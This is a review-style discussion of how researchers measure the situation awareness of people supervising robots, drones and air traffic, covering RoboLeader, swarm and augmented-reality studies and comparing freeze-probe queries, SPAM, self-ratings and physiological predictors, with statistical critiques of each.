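### When automation makes the decisions

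Endsley and Kaber divided control of a system into four functions: monitoring the displays, generating options, selecting one, and carrying it out. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), they assigned these functions to the person, the computer or both in various combinations. Thirty people then did a simulated control task at different levels of automation, and the automation failed several times.

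People had higher awareness and lower workload when the computer selected the option, but performance improved only slightly. Performance improved most when the computer carried out the choice, as long as the automation worked. When it failed, people who had not been carrying out the actions themselves recovered worse. Performance was significantly worse when the person and the computer generated options together than when either did so alone.

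Kaber and Endsley found a similar pattern in 2004, using SAGAT. Awareness was better when the computer helped with decisions than when it helped with monitoring or with carrying out actions.

These results seem to conflict with those of Endsley and Kiris, whose participants lost awareness when an expert system took over their navigation decisions. The tasks may explain the difference. Someone planning a route studies the information mainly to choose a route, so she has little reason to study it once the computer chooses for her. In a control task where the situation keeps changing, a person still has to follow events after handing over the choice, and she can use the time she saves to follow them. If this is right, a drone supervisor whose software picks the routes will stay aware of the situation only if she still has a task that requires it.

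### RoboLeader with four and eight robots

The US Army Research Laboratory tested a similar division of labour with RoboLeader, a software agent that coordinates a team of robots for a human operator. In the first experiment, reported in *RoboLeader* (Chen, Barnes and colleagues, 2010), 30 people supervised four ground robots in one mission and eight in another. Each mission lasted about half an hour. The robots followed planned routes while the operator watched their video for ten insurgents and ten bombs. Six times per mission, an obstacle or new intelligence made a robot's route unsuitable. One group had RoboLeader, which proposed a new route that they could accept or modify. The other group had to notice the problem and plan a new route themselves.

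Five times per mission, the control screen went blank except for a query and an answer box. For example, operators marked the robots' positions on a map, or said which robot had met the most insurgents or was closest to finishing its route. The researchers do not say whether the robots also stopped, so the blanking may not have been a true freeze.

| Average result | Four robots, no agent | Four robots, RoboLeader | Eight robots, no agent | Eight robots, RoboLeader |
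|---|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness score from five queries | 2.3 | 2.4 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Insurgents found, out of 10 | 6.7 | 7.0 | 5.0 | 5.5 |
| Bombs found, out of 10 | 8.3 | 8.4 | 7.3 | 7.0 |

Increasing the number of robots from four to eight nearly halved the awareness score (p < .005), and operators also found fewer targets. Part of the fall in the score may come from the queries, because a blind guess at which robot is closest to finishing is right half as often with eight robots as with four. But if the score was out of five, the standard correction for guessing suggests that guessing would explain only about 0.4 of the 1.1 points lost, even if every query had asked operators to name one robot. Most of the fall is therefore probably real, although eight positions are also harder to remember than four, even for someone who has paid attention to all of them.

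RoboLeader shortened the average mission from 23.8 minutes to 20.7 without significantly changing awareness or the number of targets found. People who had its help clicked much less often to enlarge the robots' video thumbnails. Chen and colleagues saw this as a sign of complacency, but people who clicked less did not find significantly fewer targets. They may also have needed fewer clicks because they had fewer routes to fix.

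### RoboLeader in pursuit of a truck

The second experiment used true freezes. Chen, Barnes and Qu (2011), in *RoboLeader*, asked 28 people to corner a slow-moving truck with four ground robots while looking out for insurgents in the robots' video. Each person completed four missions of about 20 minutes, each with a different amount of help:

- With no help, they entered every point on each robot's route.
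- With partial help, they chose where each robot should go and RoboLeader worked out how to get there.
- In another mission with partial help, they also had bar graphs showing how well the robots were closing in.
- With full help, RoboLeader recommended both the destinations and the routes, and they could accept, modify or reject its plans.

Five times per mission, the simulation paused, the screen went blank and the operator answered a query on paper. Awareness did not differ between the four conditions, but performance did. Without help, 63 percent of operators cornered the truck. With partial help, 96 percent did so without the graphs and 86 percent with them. With full help, 86 percent did so. A separate score for how well the robots surrounded the truck was highest with full help.

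The contrast is less surprising given the researchers' example query, which was about which routes had met the most insurgents. RoboLeader helped only with the truck, and people found between 61 and 64 percent of the insurgents in every condition. If the other queries were similar, the awareness scores would probably not follow success in the chase. Queries about which escape routes were still open, or where the truck would go next, would have been a fairer test of whether people understood the chase better when RoboLeader planned it.

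### RoboLeader and spatial ability

In the third experiment, Wright, Chen and colleagues (2013), in *The Effects of Level of Autonomy on Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-Robot Control*, put 30 people in charge of a convoy of a drone, a ground robot and the crewed vehicle they were supposedly riding in. The participants had to keep the vehicles the right distance apart, change the route to avoid fires and hostile areas, and spot armed people and vehicles on cameras that covered every direction. Each person completed one mission without help, one in which RoboLeader maintained the spacing, and one in which it also proposed route changes.

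The simulation froze three minutes into each mission and every four minutes after that, although Endsley advises randomizing the timing. At each freeze, the screen went blank and the operator answered one query on paper, often by marking a map. Queries covered the ground robot's position, the direction the crewed vehicle had been facing before its last turn, the latest route change, and areas that were on fire or hostile. No query was about the future, a weakness shared by the Army's 2015 experiment on displaying a robot's predictions.

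| Average result | No help | Help with spacing | Help with spacing and routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries correct | 70.7% | 76.0% | 76.7% |
| Targets detected | 54.6% | 65.3% | 63.5% |
| Workload rating | 69 | 55 | 47 |

RoboLeader significantly improved target detection and reduced workload, but the small rise in awareness was not significant (p = .427). However, the amount of help affected awareness differently depending on people's spatial ability (interaction p = .028). Before the missions, everyone took a test of this ability in which they saw a plane's heading on a map alongside the pilot's view of a building with four car parks, and had to say whether a marked car park was to the north, south, east or west. Without RoboLeader, the better half on this test answered 84.0 percent of the awareness queries correctly and the other half 57.4 percent. With RoboLeader, the weaker half nearly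 caught up, while the better half did not appear to benefit.

The evidence that automation most helps the people who find the job hardest is fragile. The researchers tested three interactions, and this one would not be significant after a Bonferroni correction for the three tests. The interactions with spatial ability, measured by a test of whether two rotated cubes are the same (p = .672), and with video game experience were not significant even without the correction. Each half contained 15 people who each answered five queries per mission, so each group's average for a mission rests on only 75 answers.

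The map test also resembles some of the queries, because both require people to convert what they see from a vehicle into compass directions or a place on a map. An operator who knows that the robot is just ahead and round the corner to the left, but is slow to work out that this means north-west, may score lower on both. This slowness is more of a handicap if she has to direct the robot on a map than if she only has to monitor it.

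An eye tracker showed that without help, people spent 37 percent of the mission looking at the map, largely because they had to manage the spacing there. With partial or full help, they spent 18 or 19 percent, yet they answered queries about the map at least as well. Time spent looking at a display is therefore a poor substitute for asking what the operator knows. People who scored in the top half on the map test detected fewer targets with full help than with partial help. Wright and colleagues suspect that skilled operators disengage when the agent does too much.

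### A swarm of twenty robots

An operator can keep track of four robots individually, but hardly twenty. Wattearachchi, Lakshika and colleagues (2025), in *A Study on Human-Swarm Interaction*, had 31 people help a simulated swarm of 20 robots search for the source of a signal that weakened with distance. The robots shared information with others nearby and steered themselves towards stronger signals, but they could not detect certain hazards, and a robot that entered a hazardous area stopped working. The operator received messages about the hazards, marked those areas on a tablet so that the robots would avoid them, and could swipe to push nearby robots in one direction.

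The researchers prepared their queries with a goal-directed task analysis that started from the goals of finding the target in time and limiting damage to the robots. They then sorted the information the operator needed into six groups by subject.

| Group | What the operator needs to know now | What she needs to predict |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Where the working robots and the target are | How many robots will soon be near the target |
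| Motion and spread | How fast and in which direction the robots are moving, and how scattered they are | How scattered they will be in a few seconds |
| Time | How much time is left | How much time the search still needs |
| Hazards | Which areas are hazardous and which she has marked | How many hazardous areas will appear next |
| Losses | Where robots have stopped working | How many more will soon be lost |
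| Trapped robots | Which robots are stuck between obstacles | How many more will get stuck |

When the same queries are sorted by both level and subject, a low score for projection shows designers that operators cannot predict well, and a low score for hazards shows them which part of the display to look at first.

Each search lasted five minutes and paused twice with the screen hidden. At each pause, operators answered 14 queries by choosing from five options or marking squares on a grid. The researchers told them to choose "I don't know" instead of guessing. Each operator completed one search with hazards appearing in scattered places, one with a moving hazard and one with a spreading hazard, then repeated all three in a different order. This produced 28 answers per search and more than 5,000 in all, far more than in the RoboLeader experiments.

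The researchers measured performance by the distance between the target and the average position of the working robots at the end. They correlated each person's average distance over the second set of searches with that person's average awareness score. The correlation was −0.61, so people with higher awareness tended to get the swarm closer to the target. It was about as strong for perception (−0.64, though −0.57 elsewhere in the paper) and projection (−0.60) but weaker for comprehension (−0.32). Of the six groups of information, Wattearachchi and colleagues single out location (−0.55), though they write that the groups' correlations formed no clear pattern.

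The researchers conclude that designers should concentrate on helping operators perceive and project, especially by showing more clearly where the robots and the target are. The results support this only weakly. With 31 people, the 95 percent interval around the correlation of −0.61 runs from about −0.33 to −0.79, and the interval around −0.32 runs from just above zero to about −0.6. These intervals overlap, so comprehension could matter as much as the other two levels. The researchers also chose to analyse the second set of searches partly because more of its correlations were significant, and choosing data this way tends to make correlations look stronger than they are.

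It is also unclear whether better awareness improves the search or a successful search raises awareness scores. Robots may be easier to mark on the map once they have gathered around the target than while they are scattered, which would favor operators whose search is going well. This would affect scores from the first pause less, because most of the robots had not yet arrived.

On the second attempt, the median distance from the target fell significantly with scattered hazards, from 7.8 to 2.5 metres, but rose significantly with a moving hazard, from 2.4 to 9.5 metres. Performance improved with a spreading hazard, but not significantly. Overall awareness did not change significantly in any of the three scenarios. The researchers describe the interface as learnable, which fits the results for scattered hazards but not for the moving hazard.

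### Augmented reality compared with a phone

Someone who works in the same room as a robot has to watch both the robot and her surroundings, unlike swarm operators, who see their robots only on a tablet. Qu, Fronk and colleagues (2026), in *Better Situational Awareness in AR-HRC*, tested whether augmented reality, which overlays graphics on a person's view of the real world, helps people keep track of both. Thirty people did a mock search and rescue with one four-legged robot. The robot explored a cluttered room and identified tables where help was needed. The participant followed its directions to each table and worked on a word puzzle there.

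Fifteen participants wore a headset that drew the robot's position, its planned path and their own route over their view of the room, and also showed a small map. The other fifteen saw the same information on a phone map, but also wore the headset so that the researchers could track their eyes and blank their view in the same way. Participants did not command the robot, which followed a fixed path by remote control. The task therefore resembles the monitoring part of supervisory control more than the whole job.

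The researchers froze the mission three times while participants were walking between tables. Each time, the headset went white, the robot stopped, and the participant stood still and answered six questions. Three were about the robot and three about the surroundings, with one for each level of awareness. Just before the first freeze, a remote-controlled car drove across the participant's path. Participants were asked which way the car was moving, whether it was heading for their path, and whether it would pass in front of them or behind. They were also asked where the robot was, whether it was getting closer, and whether it could hit them if they stayed where they were.

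Augmented reality improved perception of the robot (p = .028) but not comprehension or projection, and it did not improve awareness of the surroundings at any level. The improvement came mainly from the question at the first freeze, when 13 of the 15 people with augmented reality knew where the robot was, compared with 7 of the 15 with a phone. Qu and colleagues report p = .02 for this difference, but Fisher's exact test, which is better suited to such small groups, gives p = .05. The two later questions about perception of the robot showed no significant difference. Qu and colleagues explain that the question at the second freeze was easy, and that at the third the robot was so close that people could hear where it was. Blanking a display does not block sound, so people who share a room with a robot may be able to answer a query by listening.

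Some questions also gave away information. "What was the person doing?" reveals that somebody had entered the room, which was the subject of the previous question. If people who had noticed nothing could still work out an answer, this could hide a difference between the interfaces, though it would not favour either one.

The eye-tracking data suggest why awareness of the surroundings did not improve. People with a phone spent 65 percent of their fixation time (the time their eyes rested on something) looking at the phone and 29 percent looking at the room. People with augmented reality spent 35 percent on the small map, 28 percent on the graphics overlaid on the room, and 30 percent on the room itself. The map and overlays together took up about as much attention as the phone did, even though the researchers had tried to make the overlays unobtrusive.

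The researchers also found that people with augmented reality moved their eyes faster between points, and that this statistically accounted for their better perception of the robot at the first freeze. The analysis included only 28 people, and the interval for the indirect effect barely excludes zero (0.003 to 0.382). Their eyes may have moved faster simply because they were looking around a large space instead of at a small screen.

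Performance did not clearly differ between the two interfaces. People took an average of 73 seconds to walk between the first four tables with augmented reality and 82 seconds with a phone (p = .40). Walking time is a poor measure of awareness of the robot, however, because both interfaces showed people exactly where to go.

### Studies without a freeze

Some well-known experiments on supervising vehicles measured awareness without freezing the display, so their results should be kept separate from those of experiments that used freezes. In Cummings and Guerlain (2007), operators supervised missiles in flight and answered queries only at the end of each trial. Questioning operators after a mission avoids interrupting their work, but it reliably captures only their awareness at the end.

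RoboFlag is a game like "capture the flag" in which each player directs a team of robots by choosing from a menu of manoeuvres, such as guarding a position or chasing an opponent. *Enhancing RoboFlag Users' Situational Awareness* (Shankar, Jin and colleagues, 2004) compared the original interface with two new ones, without using queries. The first new interface grouped the manoeuvres into attack, defence and general commands and hid settings that players rarely needed. The second also coloured each robot by its remaining fuel and changed its shape to show what it was doing.

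After playing with each interface, 24 people rated their own awareness with a short form of SART. The average combined score was 0.7 for the original interface, 6.8 for the first new one and 7.5 for the second. Scores for the two new interfaces did not differ significantly.

The improvement over the original interface is very large, but everyone used the original first, while they were still learning the game. Players would probably have felt more aware in their second and third games even if the interface had stayed the same. The comparison between the two new interfaces is fairer because their order was swapped for half of the players, and it gives little evidence that adding fuel and activity to the robots' icons helped. The researchers did not record game scores, so it is unknown whether players who felt more aware also played better. Freezing the game a few times to ask which robots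 were low on fuel would have tested the second interface directly.

### When awareness and performance moved apart

Awareness and performance both fell when operators in the first RoboLeader experiment supervised eight robots instead of four. Each additional video feed left less attention for the others, and operators needed that attention both to find targets and to answer queries. In the swarm study, people with better awareness also performed better, which may partly reflect general skill. In the second RoboLeader experiment, people who played video games at least weekly had better awareness than those who played less, and they also cornered the truck more often when they had no help from the agent. A correlation across people therefore doesn't show how much raising one person's awareness would improve her performance.

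Awareness scores and task performance diverged mostly when software took over some of the work. RoboLeader's routes could trap the truck whether or not the operator knew why they worked, so the success rate depended on both the operator and the agent, while the queries measured only the operator's awareness. Awareness can also improve without much effect on performance. In Endsley and Kaber's experiment, people understood more when the computer selected the options, but had little opportunity to use that understanding to improve their results.

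Some of the apparent separations between awareness and performance may be failures to detect a change in awareness. In the convoy experiment, each average for awareness came from 150 answers. Even if these were independent, the 95 percent margin of error for the difference between two conditions would be about 10 percentage points. The observed rise of 6 points with RoboLeader is therefore compatible with no effect, but also with a rise of 16 points, which would be larger than the improvement in target detection. The fall in awareness with eight robots was large enough to detect, but an experiment with only five queries per mission cannot show that awareness stayed the same.

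The choice of performance measure matters as much as the choice of queries. To get the swarm to the target, operators had to know where the robots and the target were, and the queries tested that knowledge. In the truck chase and the augmented reality study, people could do well on the main performance measure without knowing much of what the queries covered. Researchers testing whether awareness helps should include at least one outcome that an operator can improve only by understanding the situation, such as how soon she notices that a robot is heading into danger.

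The best such outcome is probably recovery from a failure, but none of the three RoboLeader experiments tested how operators coped when the agent failed. Chen and colleagues mention a separate experiment in which RoboLeader was unreliable. People were less successful at finding safe routes when it omitted information than when it gave incorrect information. An operator can check a false warning against the map, but to notice that a warning is missing, she has to know enough about the situation to expect one. Freezing the mission shortly before the agent misses a hazard would show whether she knows enough.

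## Hidden displays compared with other ways of measuring awareness

Hiding the displays may penalize operators for forgetting things they don't need to remember. A drone supervisor who can't recall the third drone's charge may know where the screen shows it and need only a second to read it. Durso, Hackworth and colleagues (1999) argue in *Situation Awareness As a Predictor of Performance* that an air traffic controller need not memorize an aircraft's call sign, as long as she knows where to find it when she has to speak to the pilot. This would explain why the controllers in Atlanta recalled so few call sign numbers. If knowing where to look is part of awareness, researchers should leave the displays on and time operators' answers.

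Endsley replies that time-critical work requires an integrated understanding of the situation, which a person can't assemble by looking up facts one at a time. In the drone mission, the screen may not show that the fourth drone will now arrive before the second. The operator has to work this out from positions, speeds and routes. Even if she knows where to find that information, she will work it out only if something makes her suspect that the order has changed.

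This is a good defence of queries about comprehension, projection, and changes that trigger no alarm. It is much weaker for details that operators look up when needed, such as a call sign. Before a study, researchers could ask experts which facts an operator must already have in mind when trouble starts, and hide the displays mainly for those. They could also ask similar queries with the displays hidden in one mission and visible in another. An operator who fails when the displays are hidden but answers correctly within two seconds when they are visible knows where to look. One who is wrong or slow in both missions has probably lost track of what is happening.

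### How much the score depends on memory

Hiding the displays may also give people with good memories an advantage. Endsley's fighter pilots still answered accurately five or six minutes into a freeze, which is some evidence against this. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (Moens, Lydon and colleagues, 2026), which compared 14 earlier reviews, reports that Endsley's review of studies on this question found no support for a link between SAGAT scores and working memory, the capacity to hold information in mind while using it. *Exploring the Effects of Working Memory Capacity, Attention, and Expertise* (Özcan, Çakır and Say, 2013) found that simulator pilots' awareness was related to their expertise and their ability to suppress distracting responses, but not to working memory.

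Two other groups did find links with complex working memory, which psychologists test by having people remember items while doing another task. Durso, Bleckley and Dattel (2006), in *Does situation awareness add to the validity of cognitive tests?*, used an air traffic simulation. Cak, Say and Misirlisoy (2020) tested 36 professional pilots in a full-flight simulator with both SPAM and SAGAT. Differences in expertise may explain some of the disagreement between studies. In research on flight awareness, the best predictor for novices was spatial working memory, while the best predictor for experts was a learned skill at storing meaningful patterns of flight information in long-term memory. Expertise can't explain all of the disagreement, though, because Cak and colleagues found their link in professionals.

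Someone with better working memory may keep better track of four drones and deserve a higher score, so a link between memory and scores wouldn't prove that the test is unfair. The same ambiguity affects *The effect of working memory training on situation awareness*, in which 20 people practised a demanding memory task for two weeks. Their SAGAT scores rose significantly, while those of 18 people in a control group did not. The training may have improved their awareness during the flight, or only their ability to remember what they had seen once the screens went blank.

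Asking the same questions with and without the display is more informative. Durso, Bleckley and Dattel predicted people's performance in the simulation from tests of intelligence, memory, personality and other traits, then added their awareness scores. Scores from SPAM, which leaves the displays visible, improved the predictions. Scores from the same questions asked with the displays hidden added nothing for two of the three performance measures and only 2 percent for the third. They also tended to correlate more with the cognitive tests than SPAM scores did.

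In this experiment, the hidden-display questions seem to have measured mostly what the other tests already covered. This result is the best evidence for the memory objection, but it has another possible explanation. People who answer quickly with the display visible may be good at reading it, which would also help them perform well in the simulation.

### Awareness that people cannot report

People may act on awareness that they cannot describe. An operator might zoom in on the second drone because its track looks odd, then answer during the freeze that all four drones were on course. *Measuring Driver Perception* argues that freezes miss this implicit awareness, along with anything the person has forgotten, because they test recollection. The alternative it describes still relied on recollection, since drivers crossed real intersections and, for safety, answered computer-generated queries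 only after they had parked.

To detect implicit awareness, researchers have to examine behaviour. They can stage an event, such as a pilot repeating an instruction incorrectly, and time how long the operator takes to correct it, or they can track the operator's eye movements. Moens and colleagues describe studies in which eye movements did not correlate with direct measures of awareness but were more strongly associated with performance than those measures were. The eye movements may have reflected awareness that people couldn't report, but they may also have reflected effort, which would improve performance too.

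The drone study could test this more directly. Researchers could check whether operators who answer that the second drone is on course had looked at it or selected it unusually often in the seconds before the freeze. If they had, they were probably responding to the detour without being able to report it. The researchers would need to compare these missions with ones in which the drone didn't turn, since some operators check the second drone often out of habit.

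### How SPAM works

Durso and colleagues ran SPAM over the controllers' telephone line. The same steps work with a prompt on a drone supervisor's screen:

1. The experimenter sends a prompt while the mission continues and every display stays on.
2. The operator accepts the prompt when she can spare the attention. Researchers record the delay, usually as a sign of workload.
3. The experimenter reads out one query and starts a timer.
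4. The operator answers, checking the displays if she needs to, and the experimenter stops the timer.
5. Researchers compare the answer with the true state of the mission at that moment. They use the response times for correct answers as the measure of awareness.

Suppose two operators are asked which drone will reach its search area next. One immediately says "the fourth". The other looks at the map, compares two routes and gives the same answer seven seconds later. Both would get the same score for accuracy, but their response times suggest that only the first already knew the answer.

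A clearer map also produces faster answers, and the scores can't separate this benefit from better awareness.

Other real-time probes omit the prompt, so the operator can't choose when to hear the question. Researchers can make these questions seem natural by having someone play a commander who calls to ask which drone will arrive first.

### The FAA's comparison in air traffic control

Durso and colleagues compared SPAM with three other measures in research for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Twelve controllers who worked as instructors and averaged almost 19 years in air traffic control each directed simulated traffic in five half-hour scenarios. In two scenarios, people playing the roles of pilots and a colleague made deliberate errors for the controller to catch. In each of the other three, the researchers used SPAM, a version of SAGAT or a version of SART, and they varied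 which measure went with which scenario.

For SPAM and SAGAT, each controller answered three queries about the present, such as which of two aircraft was lower, and three about the future, such as whether two aircraft would come into conflict. The SAGAT version differed from Endsley's procedure. The simulation stopped for one query at a time, at moments the researchers chose to suit the queries, and the controller turned from the radar to a laptop to answer. Every query had only two answer options.

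The researchers then tested how well each measure predicted two kinds of performance. An expert evaluated the controllers' work and counted the actions they still had to take at the end to move every aircraft through their airspace. Fewer remaining actions meant more efficient work. The researchers could also include the controllers' workload ratings in the predictions.

| Awareness measure | Variation in the expert's evaluation that it predicted | Variation in remaining actions that it predicted |
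|---|---|---|
| SPAM | 53%, from present queries and mental demand | 13%, from response times to future queries |
| SAGAT version | 14%, from future queries | 74%, from present queries, future queries and effort |
| SART version | 35%, from spare attention and mental demand | 27%, from demands on attention and understanding |
| Deliberate errors (working alone) | 69%, from errors caught and time pressure | 29%, from controllers' ratings of their own performance |

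In the SAGAT results behind the 74 percent figure, controllers who answered more queries about the future correctly had fewer actions left, but, oddly, those who answered more about the present correctly had more left. The four controllers who did well on the present and badly on the future had an average of 24 actions left, compared with 8 for the two with the opposite pattern. Durso and colleagues suggest that controllers who concentrate on the present neglect the future. If so, combining the two kinds of query into one score would hide the awareness that matters most for efficiency.

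All these percentages are uncertain because the study had only twelve controllers. The researchers used a procedure that added any predictor with a p-value below .15. With eight predictors, such as six workload ratings and two query scores, it would have a 73 percent chance of selecting at least one by luck if they were all unrelated to the outcome and to each other. Some of the workload ratings were nearly duplicates, so the real chance was lower, but still substantial. The results for mental demand also look unstable, since controllers who reported more of it received worse evaluations in the SART scenario but better ones in the SPAM scenario. The study gives some reason to use both kinds of query, but it can't establish which is better.

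### Delayed answers and extra work

The controllers took almost ten seconds to answer the telephone, then another four to answer the query. The delay lets a busy controller deal with the traffic first, but it also lets her choose when researchers test her. Endsley argues that this biases the results towards moments of low workload. If a failing drone keeps the supervisor busy from 11:00 to 11:40, she may leave an 11:05 prompt until she has caught up with the rest of the mission. A freeze at 11:05 would show what she had lost track of.

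This bias could make a hectic interface look as good as a calm one, because operators using it would wait longer before accepting each query. Researchers should therefore report how long operators waited with each interface and how many queries they never accepted.

The delays are hard to interpret. In the FAA study, controllers who took longer to answer the telephone had caught more of the deliberate errors in an earlier scenario (p < .03). They may have answered slowly because they were watching the traffic closely and didn't want to look away.

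Moens and colleagues report that SPAM scores also correlate with workload. A busy operator may take longer to answer even when she knows the answer. This is a particular problem for research on supervisory control, because automation is often meant to reduce workload. If operators answer faster with automation, they may understand the mission better or may just have more time to answer.

Real-time probes such as SPAM, which leave the mission running, can also be disruptive. In Endsley's review, 6 of 15 studies of these probes found that they harmed performance or increased workload, while none of 11 studies found such harm from SAGAT. A difference this large would be unlikely if the true rates were equal (p = .02 by Fisher's exact test), but the studies used different tasks and may not have been equally able to detect harm. Moens and colleagues, however, mention a construction study in which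 SPAM was less intrusive than SAGAT.

### Why self-ratings disagree with query scores

People can't easily rate their awareness of things they have missed. A supervisor who wrongly expects the second drone to arrive next may rate her awareness as excellent because she has no reason to doubt it. In a 2020 review, Endsley compared self-ratings with scores from SAGAT and SPAM. Some studies found moderate correlations between these scores and ratings from SART, a self-rating questionnaire, but most found no significant correlation.

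Self-ratings seem to measure confidence and workload more than knowledge. In a QUASA study that Moens and colleagues describe, people with higher SART self-ratings were more confident in their answers but less accurate.

The usual SART formula makes workload part of the score:

SART score = understanding − (demands on attention − spare attention)

If automation lowers an operator's rating of the demands from 6 to 3, her score rises by 3 even if she doesn't understand the mission any better. The mission's outcome can also affect her ratings.

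The FAA study used separate ratings instead of this formula, but they were still misleading. Controllers who said they understood the situation better had more actions left to complete at the end. Their ratings of understanding and situational awareness correlated at 0.88, so asking about both added little.

Self-ratings are still useful alongside queries as a sign of confidence, but researchers shouldn't use them alone to conclude that one interface improves awareness.

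Observer ratings avoid the problem of people judging themselves, but an observer can see only behaviour. A supervisor whose drones are flying well may do almost nothing for ten minutes, whether she is following them closely or daydreaming. Even in healthcare, where staff talk and act constantly, Moens and colleagues found that ratings of awareness were often less reliable than ratings of other skills, such as communication.

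### Predicting freeze scores from physiological signals

Sensors could in principle track awareness continuously without questioning the operator. *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals* (Smith, Endsley and Clark, 2025; journal version April 2026) tested whether signals from the body can predict scores from freezes. This Endsley is Tristan Endsley, not Mica Endsley.

In the preprint, 31 people each completed a 24-minute simulation of an aircraft's systems. They watched gauges, took over when the autopilot failed, responded to radio messages and kept the fuel tanks at the right levels. The simulation froze twelve times, at random intervals of 1.5 to 2.5 minutes. Each time, the displays went blank and the participants answered 18 yes-or-no questions, six for each level of awareness, from a bank of 91.

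Participants wore sensors that recorded electrical activity in the brain (EEG), blood oxygen in the brain, eye movements, heart activity, breathing, and changes in skin conductance. The researchers adjusted the query scores for difficulty and averaged them over three consecutive freezes to reduce noise. They then built linear models to predict these averages from the sensor signals.

They tested each model on data they had not used to build it. The measure of accuracy, Q², is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average score, and negative for predictions worse than that.

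| Model | Perception | Comprehension | Projection | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model using all six sensors | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| Six single-sensor models combined | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.41 |
| EEG and eye-tracking models combined | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.48 |

The researchers also randomly shuffled the awareness scores and rebuilt the six-sensor models 50 times. None of these models did as well as the real ones, so the signals contain information about the scores. But the predictions were rough, with the combined six-sensor model's average error for total awareness at 0.60 standard deviations, compared with 0.82 when the scores were shuffled. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that the predictions may not yet be accurate enough to use during real operations.

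The models would probably do worse with a new operator. Smith and colleagues trained and tested them on different moments from the same people, so a model could learn who tends to score well and identify them by, for example, their usual pupil size. Averaging over three freezes may also have made the test too easy, because a score in the test data could share two of its three freezes with a score in the training data. The comparison with shuffled scores can't rule out either advantage, because shuffling removes both. The researchers did test models on people left out of the training data when choosing which model to use, but the accuracy figures in the table don't come from those tests.

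Predictions from sensors also can't be more trustworthy than the scores that researchers use to train the models. If a freeze score depends partly on memory, the model will learn to predict memory as well as awareness. *Situational Awareness Prediction for Remote Tower Controllers* describes a study that instead predicted SPAM scores from eye movements and variation in heart rate. Since SPAM scores and heart rate both change with workload, a model could appear to predict awareness when it is predicting workload.

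Even an accurate overall awareness score would be of limited help to a drone supervisor, because it could alert her that she was losing track of the mission but not show which drone she had lost track of. Researchers who want to improve a display will still need queries to identify the information that operators are missing.

### Choosing a measure

Moens and colleagues recommend SAGAT as the best current practice for comparing interfaces in a simulator, provided that researchers follow its procedure. This seems right for the drone study. A few timed queries in separate missions, with the displays visible, would cover the details that operators sensibly look up.

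Blanking displays is harder in operational tests, the final tests of a military system before it enters service. These tests are supposed to resemble real missions, so pausing one to ask questions would defeat much of its purpose. Green and colleagues at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a US defence research organization, suggest adding a short separate test for queries. Some of the participants could fly a realistic mission in a simulator, or take part in a field exercise of less than a day that allows pauses. The testers would restrict what can happen in this test so that they know the correct answers.

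Green and colleagues recommend this effort for systems designed to improve awareness, and they recommend comparing such systems with the ones they replace. For other systems, they think established self-ratings may be enough to check that awareness hasn't fallen. This advice is hard to reconcile with the evidence on self-ratings and with their own conclusion that surveys are inadequate for current systems. If a new autopilot made operators more relaxed and less aware, their self-ratings could easily miss the drop in awareness.

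Green and colleagues also propose using the reports that soldiers already make. Commanders list essential elements of information, the most important facts they need about the enemy and the surroundings. Testers could measure what share of these facts operators report, how accurate the reports are and how long they take. This wouldn't interrupt anyone, but Green and colleagues stress that nobody has validated it. An operator may also know something but be too busy to report it, so the measure would mix awareness with performance.

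Awareness is also difficult to measure in large command exercises, because people in several places need testing at the same moment. In *Situation Awareness Measurement*, Salmon, Stanton and colleagues reviewed 17 measures for such settings, judged existing techniques inadequate and recommended combining several.

Researchers can sometimes ask brief questions during live operations. *Toward Measurement of Situation Awareness in Autonomous Vehicles* (2017) describes Daze, which asks drivers about events on the road through alerts like those in a navigation app. The researchers tried it both in a simulator and on real roads. A similar prompt could ask a drone supervisor whether an aircraft has just changed course, and researchers could check her answer against the flight log. The supervisor should be free to ignore the prompt, although researchers will then learn least about her busiest moments.

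| Purpose | Main measure | Useful addition | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing interfaces in a simulator | Queries during freezes with hidden displays | SPAM in separate missions, for details operators can look up | Scores may depend partly on memory |
| Operational test | Queries during freezes in a short simulator session or a field exercise with pauses | Speed and accuracy of reports in the main test | Awareness may differ under the pressure of the full mission |
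| Live operation | Brief queries that operators can postpone or ignore | Time taken to notice real events | Queries add work, and operators tend to answer at quiet moments |
| Continuous monitoring | Eye tracking, with EEG where operators can sit still | Occasional queries to check the predictions | Predictions are rough and don't identify what the operator has missed |

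## How well scores detect differences and predict performance

Suppose researchers give the drone supervisors a clearer map, and the average score at the freezes rises from 60 to 75 percent. If the map improved awareness, the test has detected the improvement. But the drones mostly fly themselves, so all four may get home with either map, in which case the scores would not predict mission outcomes. Conversely, scores that depended mainly on general ability would predict which operators run missions well, but would hardly change when the map improved.

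A measure's sensitivity is how often it detects a difference in awareness that researchers expect. Its predictiveness is how strongly its scores are associated with task performance. The best-known figures for both come from Endsley's 2021 review of 243 studies, *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness*. The review reports high sensitivity and predictiveness for SAGAT, but the sensitivity figure is probably somewhat inflated, and the predictiveness figure certainly is.

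### Detecting an expected difference

Endsley looked for studies in which theory predicted a difference in awareness, for example between two displays, two levels of automation, or experts and novices. She then counted how often each measure detected the predicted difference.

| Measure | Expected differences detected |
|---|---|
| SAGAT, all 152 studies | 85.5% |
| SAGAT, 64 studies that followed the procedure and had adequate samples | 94% |
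| SAGAT, seven studies in robotics | 93% |
| SACRI, four studies | 75% |
| QUASA, six studies | 67% |
| SPAM | 64% |
| Other real-time probes | 73% |

The 64 studies behind the 94 percent figure froze the scenario, scored answers by level or by query instead of as one total, and tested enough people. Some of the other 88 studies asked queries only at the end of a trial or froze the scenario only once or twice. The percentages imply that about 60 of the 64 studies found the expected difference, compared with about 70 of the other 88 (80 percent).

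These restrictions are reasonable, since Endsley had been giving much the same advice about freezes and sample sizes since 1995. But a larger sample makes any measure more likely to detect a real difference, so unless the SPAM studies met similar conditions, it is fairer to compare SPAM's 64 percent with SAGAT's 85.5 percent than with its 94 percent. SAGAT is still well ahead in that comparison.

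The robotics figure is encouraging for research on people who supervise drones. It presumably represents six clear detections and one borderline result, because Endsley's scoring gave half a point when a result narrowly missed significance. But it rests on only seven studies. If the true detection rate in robotics were only 60 percent, there would still be about a 16 percent chance that at least six of seven studies detected a difference.

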